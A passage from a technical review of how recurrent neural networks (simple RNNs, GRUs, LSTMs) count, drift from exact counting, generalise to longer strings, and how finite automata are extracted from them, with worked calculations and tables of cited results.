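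To score well on both measures, a network has to predict b almost to the end of the b's and then switch to c in time. A network that always switched after 2,000 b's, whatever the number of a's, would get every c right but only about 97.6% of all symbols. All three networks without noise do better than that, so their predictions must depend on the number of a's.

Their counts may still be slightly off. If Merrill rounded in the usual way, an accuracy of 99.9% is two to six wrong predictions per string. One of these is the first b, which no network can predict. The GRU and the LSTM therefore probably switch to c one to five symbols too early, and the simple RNN at most about one symbol too early.

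These networks are far from the saturated limit. With two units, a saturated simple RNN has at most five configurations and a saturated GRU at most nine, while a machine for this task needs more than 2,000. The networks without noise must therefore use values between the saturated ones. For example, a single unit could move slightly in one direction at every a and back at every b. Since its values lie between −1 and 1, some steps must be smaller than 0.001 for it to count to 2,200. Noise of 0.1 is over a hundred times larger and wipes out such a count. An LSTM's cell can move by a whole unit at each step, so the same noise does much less harm.

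(Merrill doesn't state whether the noise stayed on during the test. If it did, the errors in a counting cell would add up to about 6.5 over 4,200 steps, which is hard to square with a perfect score on c.)

Merrill offers two explanations for the conflict with Weiss and colleagues' results, the first of which is the training objective. An acceptor gets one yes-or-no label for a string of perhaps a thousand symbols, while a language model gets a target at every symbol, which may make counting easier to learn. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the objective, because Merrill also used strings up to ten times as long and fewer units.

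The second explanation is that simple RNNs and GRUs can count only in unstable ways, which noise during training keeps them from learning. Merrill's web page *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks* therefore suggests a narrower claim, that the theory describes what regularised networks can learn. Regularisation techniques, such as adding noise, discourage a network from overfitting its training data. Merrill reports only one level of noise and no other technique. The result for noise may not carry over to weight decay, another common technique, because weight decay keeps the weights small and so pulls a network away from the saturated limit.

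For extraction, Merrill's results without noise are a clear warning against choosing a DFA for a GRU merely because saturated GRUs are finite-state.

### Counters that turn many times

The counter for $a^nb^n$ changes direction only once, from up to down, but the counter for balanced brackets may have to change direction any number of times. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained all three architectures on this harder kind of counting, which they call dynamic.

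Besides balanced brackets of one type, they used "shuffles", which interleave balanced strings of different bracket types. In Shuffle-2, round and square brackets each have to balance separately, so ([)] is allowed although the two pairs cross. One counter per type is enough, and Shuffle-6, which has six types, needs six. For comparison, they added properly nested brackets of two types, a language that excludes ([)] and that counter machines cannot recognize.

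The networks had to predict, at every position, which brackets could come next. Opening brackets are always possible, so for the shuffles the task is to know which counters are above zero. A string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. The training strings had 2 to 50 symbols. There were 10,000 of them for each language except Shuffle-6, which had 30,000. One test used new strings of the same lengths and the other used strings of 52 to 100 symbols, with 5,000 strings in each. The table gives the median of ten runs, first for the short strings and then for the long ones:

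| Language | Units | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, one type | 3 | 41.9% / 7.2% | 100% / 84.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 55.4% / 2.8% | 99.9% / 93.1% | 100% / 99.4% |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 41.4% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 85.1% | 100% / 98.1% |
| Nested, two types | 4 | 12.2% / 0.0% | 25.1% / 0.1% | 31.3% / 0.2% |

The LSTM's results fit the theory closely. It learned the three counter languages and failed on the one that needs a stack. One unit was enough for balanced brackets and two for Shuffle-2. In a plot of an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of its eight cells follow the six bracket depths.

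The GRU is harder to classify. On balanced brackets, the best GRU scored 95.6% on long strings, below the worst LSTM's 99.98%. On Shuffle-6 the ranges overlap, with the best GRU at 97.3% and the worst LSTM at 82.9%. So the architecture is a better guide to how a typical network performs than to how any particular network does, including the one an automaton is extracted from.

The GRU's perfect median on short strings is also surprising for a finite-state machine of its size. Brackets in a string of 50 symbols can nest 25 deep. Tracking that depth takes 26 states, and a saturated GRU with three units has at most 27, so it would have to learn to use nearly all of them. More likely, the GRU counts with values between the saturated ones, as Merrill's did, and becomes inaccurate as the strings get longer.

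The simple RNN couldn't even learn the training strings. A saturated one with three units has at most nine configurations, so it can't track deep nesting. But Merrill's simple RNN had only two units and counted past 2,000. The training objective can't explain this difference, because Suzgun and colleagues also gave their networks a target at every symbol. The difference more likely comes from how often the count changes direction. For $a^nb^nc$, a network only has to count up once and then back down by the same amount. In a bracket string, steps up and down have to cancel repeatedly and at every depth, but tanh makes steps near the ends of its range smaller than steps in the middle.

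Success on an easier task can hide a network's limits. Suzgun and colleagues trained an LSTM with four units to predict only the last closing bracket in strings of nested brackets of two types. It reached perfect accuracy on the training and test strings, apparently through a complicated form of counting, but no LSTM came close to learning the language itself.

### Why the test strings must be longer

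On short strings with one type of bracket, the GRU and the LSTM both have a median accuracy of 100%, and they differ only on long strings. A DFA can imitate a counter up to any fixed length, so either a DFA or a counter machine could achieve perfect accuracy at the training length.

The experiments in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* illustrate the problem, partly by accident. They compared the LSTM with the QRNN on two languages. The first contains the strings over a and b in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5. The second is $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$. The saturated theory makes these predictions about which networks can recognise them:

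| Network | Difference below 5 | $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, linear decoder | yes | yes |
| QRNN, linear decoder | no | no |
| QRNN, two-layer decoder | yes | no |
| Two-layer QRNN, linear decoder | yes | yes |

The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 64 symbols, and the networks had to classify every prefix. The test sets had 10,000 strings each, at lengths that doubled from 64 to 2,048. For the first language, the researchers drew every symbol at random. For the second, they drew half of the strings this way and began the other half with $a^nb^n$ for a random $n$ up to 32, because otherwise nearly every positive example would have begun with ab or aabb.

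The first results seemed to match the table exactly, but success at length 64 was not evidence of a counter. At that length, the QRNN with a linear decoder could not fully learn the first language, and the other three networks could. On the second language, both versions of the one-layer QRNN did no better than always giving the more common answer. These experiments used fo-pooling, and a one-layer fo-QRNN is finite-state when saturated, so it shouldn't recognise the first language with any decoder. It still learned the language at length 64 when it had a two-layer decoder.

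The erratum repeats the experiments with the ifo version. All four networks now reach 100% on the first language at length 64, including the one that the theory excludes, but that network's accuracy falls sooner than the others' as the strings get longer. On $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ the LSTM and the two-layer QRNN have similar accuracy at all lengths, and the one-layer QRNN is worse with either decoder. These results support the theory, but for the first language they do so only on strings longer than those in training. The paper gives no separate range of $n$ for the longer $a^nb^n\Sigma^*$ strings. If $n$ stayed below 33, those strings tested whether a network retains its decision, not whether it can count further.

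The erratum also explains why length 64 is too short, with a slip in the arithmetic. Each random symbol changes the difference $\#_a - \#_b$ by 1 or −1. The erratum gives the variance after $n$ symbols as $n/4$, which is 16 for $n = 64$, and concludes that about 95% of the strings have a difference of at most 8. But $n/4$ is the variance of the number of a's. Replacing one b by an a changes the difference by two, so its variance is four times as large:

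$$\text{Var}(\#_a - \#_b) = 4 \cdot \frac{n}{4} = n$$

For $n = 64$ the standard deviation is 8, and about 95% of the strings end with a difference of at most 16.

The argument still holds after the correction. A DFA with 33 states can track every difference from −16 to 16 and will rarely go wrong on random strings of 64 symbols. If it stays at 16 when it reads more a's, it wrongly rejects 30 a's followed by 30 b's, because it ends at −14 when the true difference is zero. Random sampling almost never produces such a string at this length. At length 2,048, the standard deviation of the difference is about 45, and roughly seven strings in ten end outside the DFA's range.

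As length grows, a smaller share of random strings belongs to the language. About 47% have a difference below 5 at length 64, but only about 9% do at length 2,048. A machine that rejects everything would be right on about 91% of whole strings at the longer length, so a network's accuracy at each length should be compared with the score from always giving the more common answer, as in the paper's plots.

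Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, applied the longer-string test on a much larger scale, with 20,910 trained models and 15 tasks. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500. In each task the network reads a string and then writes an answer, which is scored by the share of correct output symbols. They report the best result across ten random starts and several other settings, to find out whether an architecture can learn a task at all. They didn't include the GRU.

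| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four regular tasks, including parity | 100% | 100% | 20% or 50% |
| Sorting symbols (Bucket Sort) | 27.9% | 99.3% | 20% |
| Reversing a string | 62.0% | 60.9% | 50% |

The saturated theory predicts this pattern. Finite memory is enough for the regular tasks, while sorting requires a counter for each kind of symbol and reversing a string requires a record of the whole string. In a simple RNN trained on parity, the states formed four clusters, though two would have been enough. The network was apparently tracking the last symbol as well as the parity.

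A network with more memory does not necessarily learn to use it. Merrill trained LSTMs to reverse strings of about 10 symbols and tested them on strings of about 50. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 51.6% for a plain LSTM, and from 100% to 51.7% for an LSTM with attention, which can look back at every earlier symbol.

Researchers now use the same test on transformers, which have attention and no recurrent state, with predictions from C-RASP, a class of simple counting programs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tests them on strings of up to 500. They stay nearly perfect on regular languages inside the class and get worse quickly on those outside it. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers generalize to longer strings on languages based on counts but not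 on those based on parity. The simple RNN has the opposite order of difficulty, since it learns parity at all tested lengths but can't sort.

A DFA with enough states could pass the test, however long the test strings are. Delétang and colleagues concede that they can't strictly claim success at arbitrary lengths without extracting and analysing the automata.

### Negative examples that are nearly right

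For acceptors, the choice of negative examples can matter as much as length. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The easiest negative examples were random strings, the next were made by editing up to a quarter of the symbols in a string from the language, and the hardest were near misses such as $a^{n-1}b^{n+1}c^n$.

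They added two comparisons. In one, they left the LSTM's recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the final classifier. The other used a second-order network, which multiplies the input and the old state together and which, according to Dave and colleagues, has no mechanism for counting. These are the mean accuracies on $a^nb^nc^n$ over ten runs:

| Negative examples | Trained LSTM | LSTM with random weights | Second-order network |
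|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Edited | 90.2% | 78.6% | 97.3% |
| Near misses | 74.4% | 74.5% | 82.1% |

With random negatives, an LSTM with untrained memory reaches 93.1%. Most random strings don't consist of a's, then b's, then c's, so a classifier can reject them without comparing counts. With near misses, training the whole LSTM does not improve the average result. Its runs vary widely, and the best reached 87.5%, slightly above the second-order network's best of 86.4%.

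Dave and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks work mainly as finite-state machines and that the LSTM's counters tend to collapse. They partly blame the tanh between the cell and the classifier, which blurs large counts. That can't be the whole problem, since a string's membership depends on whether the counts return to zero, and tanh separates 0 from 1 easily. Their own formula for the final state of the cell on $a^nb^n$ suggests another cause. If the step up is $\xi^+$ and the step down is $\xi^-$, the cell ends at

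$$n(\xi^+ + \xi^-)$$

which is zero only if the two steps cancel exactly. Otherwise the error grows with $n$.

Weiss and colleagues' LSTM also had to deal with near misses, and it scored 98.6% on the same language, but its test went less far beyond training. Weiss and colleagues trained up to $n = 50$ and tested up to about 150. Dave and colleagues trained on strings of at most 40 symbols, which limits $n$ to 13, and tested on strings of up to 500, which allows 166. Their LSTMs therefore had to extrapolate about four times as far relative to the training limit. Their decoder was also a single linear layer, so the LSTMs needed counter awareness, which is more to learn than a plain count.

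The training objective probably matters here too. On balanced brackets of one type, Dave and colleagues' acceptors averaged 82.9% with edited negative examples, while Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs, trained to predict the next bracket, were almost perfect. This comparison is only suggestive because the test lengths also differ.

None of this shows that the LSTM can't count. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points to "golden networks", recurrent networks of a more general kind that solve $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and balanced brackets perfectly. The LSTM has such solutions too, such as the three-cell network for $a^nb^n$, but training doesn't always find them. An LSTM acceptor trained on easy negatives may score 99% on long strings and still contain no working counter, in which case there is no counter machine to extract, even though the architecture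 allows one.

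## Measurements inside trained networks: how close they come to saturation

An LSTM can learn to count and still miscount on long strings, as Weiss and colleagues found when they trained one on $a^nb^n$. They explain in a footnote that its gates don't fully saturate, so the counter's steps up and down are not quite equal. Their example is a counter that goes up by 0.99 at every a and down by 0.98 at every b.

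After $a^nb^n$ such a counter holds $0.99n - 0.98n = 0.01n$, and one further b takes it to $0.01n - 0.98$:

| $n$ | After $a^nb^n$ | After $a^nb^{n+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.88 |
| 49 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| 50 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

From $n = 50$, the string with one b too many leaves the counter nearer to zero than the correct string does. This matches the errors of Weiss and colleagues' LSTM beyond $n = 256$. If that LSTM's counter had to end within half a step of zero, its correct results up to $n = 256$ imply a mismatch of about $0.5/256$, or 0.002, per pair of a and b. This estimate is based on the network's behaviour rather than its weights, and it assumes steps of about 1.

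### Where drift comes from

A step is the product of the input gate and the candidate. Suppose that the input gate is at 1 and that the candidate is $\tanh(2 + 0.1)$ on a and $\tanh(-2 + 0.1)$ on b, where the 0.1 is a small bias that training has left in place. The table shows what happens when all of these numbers double or triple:

| Weights | Step up | Step down | Mismatch | Pairs until the error is half a step |
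|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.9705 | −0.9562 | 0.0142 | about 34 |
| × 2 | 0.99955 | −0.99900 | 0.00055 | about 900 |
| × 3 | 0.999993 | −0.999978 | 0.000016 | about 32,000 |

The bias grows with everything else, but tanh flattens so quickly that the two steps still become almost equal. On this scale, the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues would lie between the first and second rows.

A forget gate slightly below 1 also causes drift. If the cell loses a fraction $\epsilon$ of its count at each step, the error after $a^nb^n$ is about $n^2\epsilon$. The forget gate has to be above 0.99999 to keep this error within half a step at $n = 256$. This leak makes the count reach zero too early, so a string with one b too few would look right. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues erred in the other direction, so unequal steps must have outweighed any leak.

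### Exact conditions for a linear counter

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, work out what exact counting requires in the simplest possible case, a network with one unit and no squashing function. At an opening bracket it computes $h_t = Uh_{t-1} + a$, and at a closing bracket $h_t = Uh_{t-1} + b$, starting from zero. It should end at zero exactly when the string has as many opening as closing brackets, in any order. They prove that it does so if and only if

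$$\frac{a}{b} = -1 \quad\text{and}\quad U = 1$$

The proof needs only a few short strings. Here is a slightly compressed version:

- A single bracket must not end at zero, so neither $a$ nor $b$ is zero.
- The string ends at $Ua + b$. This must be zero, so $b = -Ua$.
- The string (()) ends at $U^3a + U^2a + Ub + b$, which becomes $aU(U^2 - 1)$ after substituting for $b$. This must be zero too, so $U$ is 0, 1 or −1.
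- If $U = 0$, then $b = 0$, which the first step excludes. If $U = -1$, the string (( ends at $a - a = 0$ and the network wrongly accepts it. Only $U = 1$ is left, and then $b = -a$.

Conversely, if both conditions hold, the unit always contains $a$ times the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

El-Naggar and colleagues then trained such networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets, ten times for each length. In one task the network had to decide whether the difference was positive. In the other it had to choose between positive, zero and negative. These are the average accuracies on strings of 50 brackets, for networks without a bias term:

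| Length of training strings | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 89.3% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 92.7% | 85.7% |

The trained values of $a/b$ and $U$ came closer to −1 and 1 as the training strings got longer, but in general the networks did not meet the conditions.

With $a = 1$, $b = -1$ and $U = 0.99$, four opening brackets followed by four closing ones leave an error of only 0.16, while eight of each leave an error of 0.60. Training on strings of eight brackets therefore barely penalises the wrong $U$, which suggests why networks learn so little from short strings.

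El-Naggar and colleagues leave the LSTM to future work, but its cell update has the same form. The forget gate takes the place of $U$, and the input gate times the candidate takes the place of $a$ and $b$. Only the forget gate has to be saturated. The steps don't have to be of size 1, so steps of +0.6 and −0.6 would also count correctly.

Saturating the other parts is still useful, because it makes the steps equal without fine adjustment and keeps them from varying. An unsaturated gate responds to changes in $h_{t-1}$, which depends on the count. Dave and colleagues point out that saturating the hidden state keeps the gates steady and makes the counter more consistent, but the classifier reads the same hidden state and can hardly distinguish one count from the next when it is saturated.

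### How trained counters fail

An earlier study, *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, used more common kinds of network. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks with a single unit on balanced brackets of one type. They used the next-bracket task of Suzgun and colleagues, with training strings of 2 to 50 brackets, and added 100 test strings of 1,000 brackets. The table gives averages over ten networks of each kind. The ten ReLU networks are the best of thirty, because many didn't learn the task at all.

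| Network | Lengths 2–50 (training) | Lengths 52–100 | First error in strings of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | position 917 |
| ReLU | 97.9% | 74.2% | position 872 |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | position 473 |

No LSTM or GRU got any long string entirely right, and one ReLU network got 4% of them right. The position of the first error somewhat overstates how accurately the networks count, since the task only requires them to indicate whether any bracket is open. A count can be off by several units without causing an error until it comes near zero.

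El-Naggar and colleagues used strings that alternate $j$ opening brackets with $j$ closing ones to see how each architecture goes wrong. For $j = 500$, the count should return to zero at position 1,000.

Most of the LSTMs failed a short distance before that, so their counts reached zero too early. This could happen if the steps down were larger than the steps up, or if the count leaked. With equal steps and a forget gate of 0.9999, for example, the count would reach zero about 24 symbols early. The LSTMs also did better when $j$ was small, which favours the leak, or some other effect of the count on its own updates, because the error from unequal steps alone would depend on how many brackets the network had read, regardless of their depth.

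The ReLU networks mostly failed at position 1,000, with a count still above zero, although some failed earlier. A ReLU network with a nonnegative count behaves like the linear network above, so it needs a recurrent weight of exactly 1, and training can leave the weight above or below that. The LSTM should have an easier target, because any sufficiently large input to the forget gate will do. But El-Naggar and colleagues found any saturation in only a few networks, in what they call a cursory inspection.

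Sometimes a trained network has no lasting counter that could drift. Dave and colleagues plot the cell state of an LSTM trained to accept or reject bracket strings. During a run of opening brackets, the cell state moves steadily in one direction, as a counter should. When a closing bracket arrives, the count collapses, and from then on the cell state and the hidden state follow each other closely. Tanh leaves only small numbers nearly unchanged, so the cell state has probably fallen back to values near zero. The initial weights probably don't cause such failures. On $a^nb^nc^nd^n$ with near misses as negative examples, the best LSTMs from three kinds of initial weights all scored between 86% and 87%.

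### Counting between −1 and 1

Simple RNNs and GRUs that count must use unsaturated values, and Weiss and colleagues describe the simplest way for a simple RNN to do so. One unit follows

$$h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} \pm w)$$

with plus on a and minus on b. Near zero, tanh hardly changes its input and the unit moves by almost exactly $w$. More precisely, $\tanh(x) \approx x - x^3/3$, so every step also pulls the unit towards zero by about a third of the cube of its value. The higher the count, the stronger the pull, until it cancels the step up and the unit stops rising. Over the whole of $a^nb^n$ the pulls add up to about $w^3n^4/6$. This is less than half a step only if $w$ is below roughly $1.7/n^2$:

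| Step $w$ | Value at which the unit stops rising | Largest $n$ with an error below half a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 131 |

Training could make $w$ small enough for the training strings, but on longer strings the unit would leave the range where the scheme works. To count the 2,200 a's in Merrill's longest test strings, this unit would need steps of about 0.0000004. Merrill's networks had two units and may have used a better scheme, such as a recurrent weight slightly above 1 that offsets part of the pull.

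Rounding isn't the main obstacle. Dave and colleagues estimate that 32-bit arithmetic lets a unit take about 1.5 million values between −0.9 and 0.9 that are distinguishable during training, before applying a safety factor that they leave unspecified.

A GRU can count by holding its update gate just below 1. If the candidate is 1 on an opening bracket and −1 on a closing one, and $\delta = 1 - z_t$, the two steps are

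$$+\delta(1 - h) \quad\text{and}\quad -\delta(1 + h)$$

Steps up and down have the same size only at $h = 0$. At $h = 0.5$, a step down is three times as large as a step up. With $\delta = 0.01$, a unit that has read 500 opening brackets is back at zero after only 69 closing ones. A smaller $\delta$ helps, but even with $\delta = 0.001$ the unit returns to zero after 332 closing brackets. The GRUs that El-Naggar and colleagues tested failed in this way, soon after the closing brackets began.

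The noise in Merrill's experiment was far larger than such steps, and the network cannot correct the resulting errors. Tanh corrects small errors in a saturated unit, but a unit that stores a count must keep neighbouring values apart because they represent different counts, so it also preserves the errors.

### Gates in networks trained on real data

Researchers have measured saturation directly since at least 2015. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained character-level language models on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code. They call a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9, and count how often each gate is in either state.

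Karpathy and colleagues found that several forget gates in their LSTMs were right-saturated almost all the time, and they describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators. Many gates in the second and third layers were usually near one end of their range or the other. Most gate values in the first layer lay in between, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why. *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors*, from 2017, also reports mostly intermediate values in the first layer of an LSTM that classifies radio signals. The first layer of Karpathy and colleagues' GRU rarely kept its old state.

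We can learn little about counting from thresholds this loose. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 loses 65% of its contents in ten steps, even though the gate qualifies as nearly saturated. At 0.99, it loses 63% in a hundred steps. Exact counting to 256 requires a gate above 0.99999, which looks the same in the plots as one at 0.95.

The same doubt applies to the best-known cell in the paper, which tracks the length of a line. Its value starts high after a line break and falls slowly with each character. The cell could be subtracting a fixed amount each time, but losing a fixed fraction of its value would look much the same.

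The GRUs in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) evaluated nested arithmetic expressions. Most of their update gates saturated at only one end, if at all. These gates either held a value for a time or replaced it, but seldom did both. A saturated GRU needs a gate that does both in order to store something and later overwrite it.

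States can be close to saturation even when gates are not. *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* (2016) compares LSTM and GRU memories on 500 utterances. Most GRU values were near −1 or 1, especially in the higher layers, which fits the finite-state picture. Most LSTM cells stayed near zero, but a few were below −10 or above 10, values a GRU state cannot reach.

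The strongest evidence from ordinary text is in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax* (Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi, 2020). In their language models, the vectors that update the cell took approximately two or three distinct values, much as a saturated cell adds −1, 0 or 1. Some entries correlated strongly with the depth of nested phrases, such as noun phrases inside other phrases. Shibata and colleagues conclude that this near-discreteness helps the network count depth accurately. But phrases in ordinary sentences do not nest very deeply, so a cell could count their depth accurately and still drift badly over a few hundred steps.

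### Whether training pushes networks towards saturation

A network would approach saturation if training kept enlarging all its weights together. The main evidence that training does this comes from transformers, not recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues examined 104 versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, saved at different points in its training. The norm of its weights (the length of the vector that lists them all) grew in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps.

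They explain this rate with Pythagoras' theorem. If each update $\delta_i$ is at right angles to the current weights, the squared lengths simply add up:

$$\|\theta_t\|^2 \approx \sum_{i \leq t} \|\delta_i\|^2$$

If updates have constant size and are at right angles to the weights, the norm of the weights grows as $\sqrt{t}$ over $t$ updates. In T5, the updates were nearly at right angles to the weights for most of training, and their size changed only slowly.

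Merrill and colleagues also prove that a network converges to a saturated one if all its weights diverge at the same rate. Otherwise, a weight that grew faster than the others would eventually outweigh them, and the limit would be a different network.

One way to measure saturation is to multiply all the weights of a trained transformer by 1,000 and compare its internal vectors before and after. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for RoBERTa. With random weights, it was near zero for every model except T5. Smaller transformers, with 38 million parameters, reached 1.00.

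Even a cosine similarity of 1.00 is a weak guarantee for a counter, since it may be rounded up from 0.995. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.995 differ by about 10% of their length, while counting to 256 allows an error of only about 0.2% per pair.

Norm growth also depends on the training setup. In preliminary experiments, strong weight decay stopped the growth, but the usual amounts did not. Merrill adds in a 2021 survey that if the step size shrinks exponentially, the norm converges to a finite value even if it never stops increasing.

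If an LSTM's weights grew like those of T5, doubling them would take four times as many training steps. In the example with the bias of 0.1, this doubling would extend accurate counting from 34 pairs to about 900. El-Naggar and colleagues saw no further benefit when they trained some of their bracket counters for 100 epochs instead of 30, and none of their LSTMs ever got a string of 1,000 brackets right.

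## Extracting finite-state machines, and what happens when the network counts

Measurements of gates and cells show how a network stores information, but not which automaton, if any, makes the same decisions. To find out, researchers extract a DFA and compare it with the network on new strings. The share of strings on which the two agree is the DFA's fidelity. The three main ways to build the DFA are clustering the network's states, querying the network, and merging the states of a tree.

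### Clustering the hidden states

The extractor clusters the network's state space into regions and treats each region as one DFA state. To find the transitions, it starts at $h_0$, runs the network for one step on each symbol, and records which region each symbol leads to. It then does the same from each new region, using the first vector it found there to represent the whole region.

The extracted automaton depends on the choice of regions. In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed dividing each unit's range into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^k$ regions for $k$ units. For a saturated simple RNN, $q = 2$ is exact, because each vector of −1s and 1s gets its own region. But the number of regions grows exponentially with $k$. Weiss and colleagues tried $q = 2$ on GRUs trained on languages with ten-state DFAs. Their smallest networks had $2^{50}$ regions, about $10^{15}$. After 1,000 seconds the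 extractor had often found more than 60,000 states and still had no complete DFA.

K-means clustering instead sorts the states the network has visited into a chosen number of groups. If that number is too small, a group contains states that lead to different decisions, and the method does not detect the mistake.

### Queries and counterexamples

Angluin's L* algorithm learns a DFA from accept-or-reject decisions alone. A membership query returns whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query returns whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it isn't, a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies.

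L* keeps the network's answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and treats prefixes with the same row as the same state. Suppose a network accepts the strings with an even number of b's, and the table's only column is the empty suffix. The network accepts the empty string and rejects b, so these two prefixes have different rows. Adding one symbol to either prefix gives a, b, ba or bb. The network accepts a and bb and rejects b and ba, so none of them needs a new row, and L* proposes a DFA with two states. When L* receives a counterexample to a proposed DFA, it adds a suffix as a new column, which splits at least one state in two.

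To answer a membership query, the extractor just runs the network on the string. Equivalence queries are much harder because they concern infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second automaton, whose states are regions of the network's state space. They begin with a single region and explore the network and the proposed DFA side by side. Sooner or later, two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ may reach the same region but different states of the DFA. Some suffix $s$ then makes the DFA accept one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and reject the other. The extractor runs the network on both:

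- If the network disagrees with the DFA on one of them, that string is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
- If the network agrees with the DFA on both, the region was too coarse, and the extractor trains a small classifier to split it.

The first split is more aggressive and cuts the space along ten dimensions at once, into as many as 1,024 regions, so that the search doesn't settle too early on a tiny DFA.

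The extractor checks every counterexample against the network, so each one is a real disagreement between the network and the proposed DFA. Every state of the resulting DFA is also necessary, because for any two states, some suffix separates them. But if the search finds no counterexample, the DFA may still disagree with the network on some string.

### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoid equivalence queries altogether. They need only a sample of strings, with the network's state and decision after every symbol. From this they build a prefix tree, which has a node for every prefix in the sample. For the single string abab, the tree is a chain:

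$$\epsilon \xrightarrow{a} a \xrightarrow{b} ab \xrightarrow{a} aba \xrightarrow{b} abab$$

A network trained on $(ab)^*$ accepts at the first, third and fifth nodes. The tree only memorises the sample, so it accepts nothing longer than abab. To generalise, the extractor merges two nodes if the network makes the same decision at both and their state vectors satisfy

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) > 1 - \kappa$$

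which means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the three accepting nodes merge, and the other two merge as well, the chain folds into a loop of two states that recognises $(ab)^*$ at every length. A standard minimisation algorithm then removes any duplicate states that remain.

The method draws its justification from saturation. Two different vectors of −1s and 1s with $d$ entries have a cosine of at most $1 - 2/d$, which is 0.98 for the 100 units that Merrill and Tsilivis use. Their usual setting of $\kappa = 0.01$ therefore never merges two different states of a saturated network. For a network that is only nearly saturated, they prove that merged vectors still belong to the same saturated state if

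$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \epsilon\right)$$

$\epsilon$ limits how far each vector may lie from its saturated version, with both scaled to length 1. For their settings, $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.029. In practice they didn't measure $\epsilon$, because a small $\kappa$ followed by minimisation worked well enough. A large $\kappa$ made the extracted DFA wrong. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the DFA for $(ab)^*$ accepted only the empty string.

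### What comes out when the language is regular

The usual benchmark is a set of seven regular languages over a two-letter alphabet that Tomita published in 1982. Their smallest DFAs have at most five states, including a rejecting state that some papers leave out. One language is $a^*$, another contains the strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and a third requires the numbers of a's and b's to differ by a multiple of three. A DFA needs only three states for this last language because it can track the difference modulo three without storing the full counts.

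Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extend state merging to real-number inputs by labelling transitions with intervals (*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*). They test it on the Tomita languages and on versions in which any number from 0 to 10 stands for one letter and any negative number down to −10 stands for the other. The user must supply this division of the number line. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) use clustering to extract automata from networks that include LSTMs (*On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks*).

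| Study | Networks | Method | Result on the Tomita languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | L* | all seven correct, each in under 2 seconds |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | simple RNN | state merging | six correct in every run, the seventh in 3 of 5 runs |
| Slimi and colleagues | simple RNN | state merging with intervals | 100% fidelity on all seven, with 1 to 4 states |
| Mali and colleagues | LSTM | clustering | success in 6 of 10 cases |
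| Mali and colleagues | simple RNN | clustering | success in 5 of 10 cases |
| Mali and colleagues | second-order network | clustering | success in 8 of 10 cases |

The theory leads us to expect this success for simple RNNs and GRUs. The LSTM results are more interesting because LSTMs could have counted. The LSTM succeeded in six cases out of ten and the simple RNN in five, a difference far too small to rank them. But the six successes show that an LSTM trained on a regular language can be close enough to a DFA for even a crude method to extract one.

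Weiss and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They trained 27 LSTMs and 27 GRUs on random regular languages whose smallest DFAs had five or ten states, and gave each extraction 30 seconds. The extracted DFA had exactly as many states as the target for 18 of the LSTMs and 18 of the GRUs. The LSTMs' average fidelity on strings of 1,000 symbols was at least 99.9% in seven of the nine settings and about 93% in the other two. In one of those two, an extraction stopped at a DFA with only two states.

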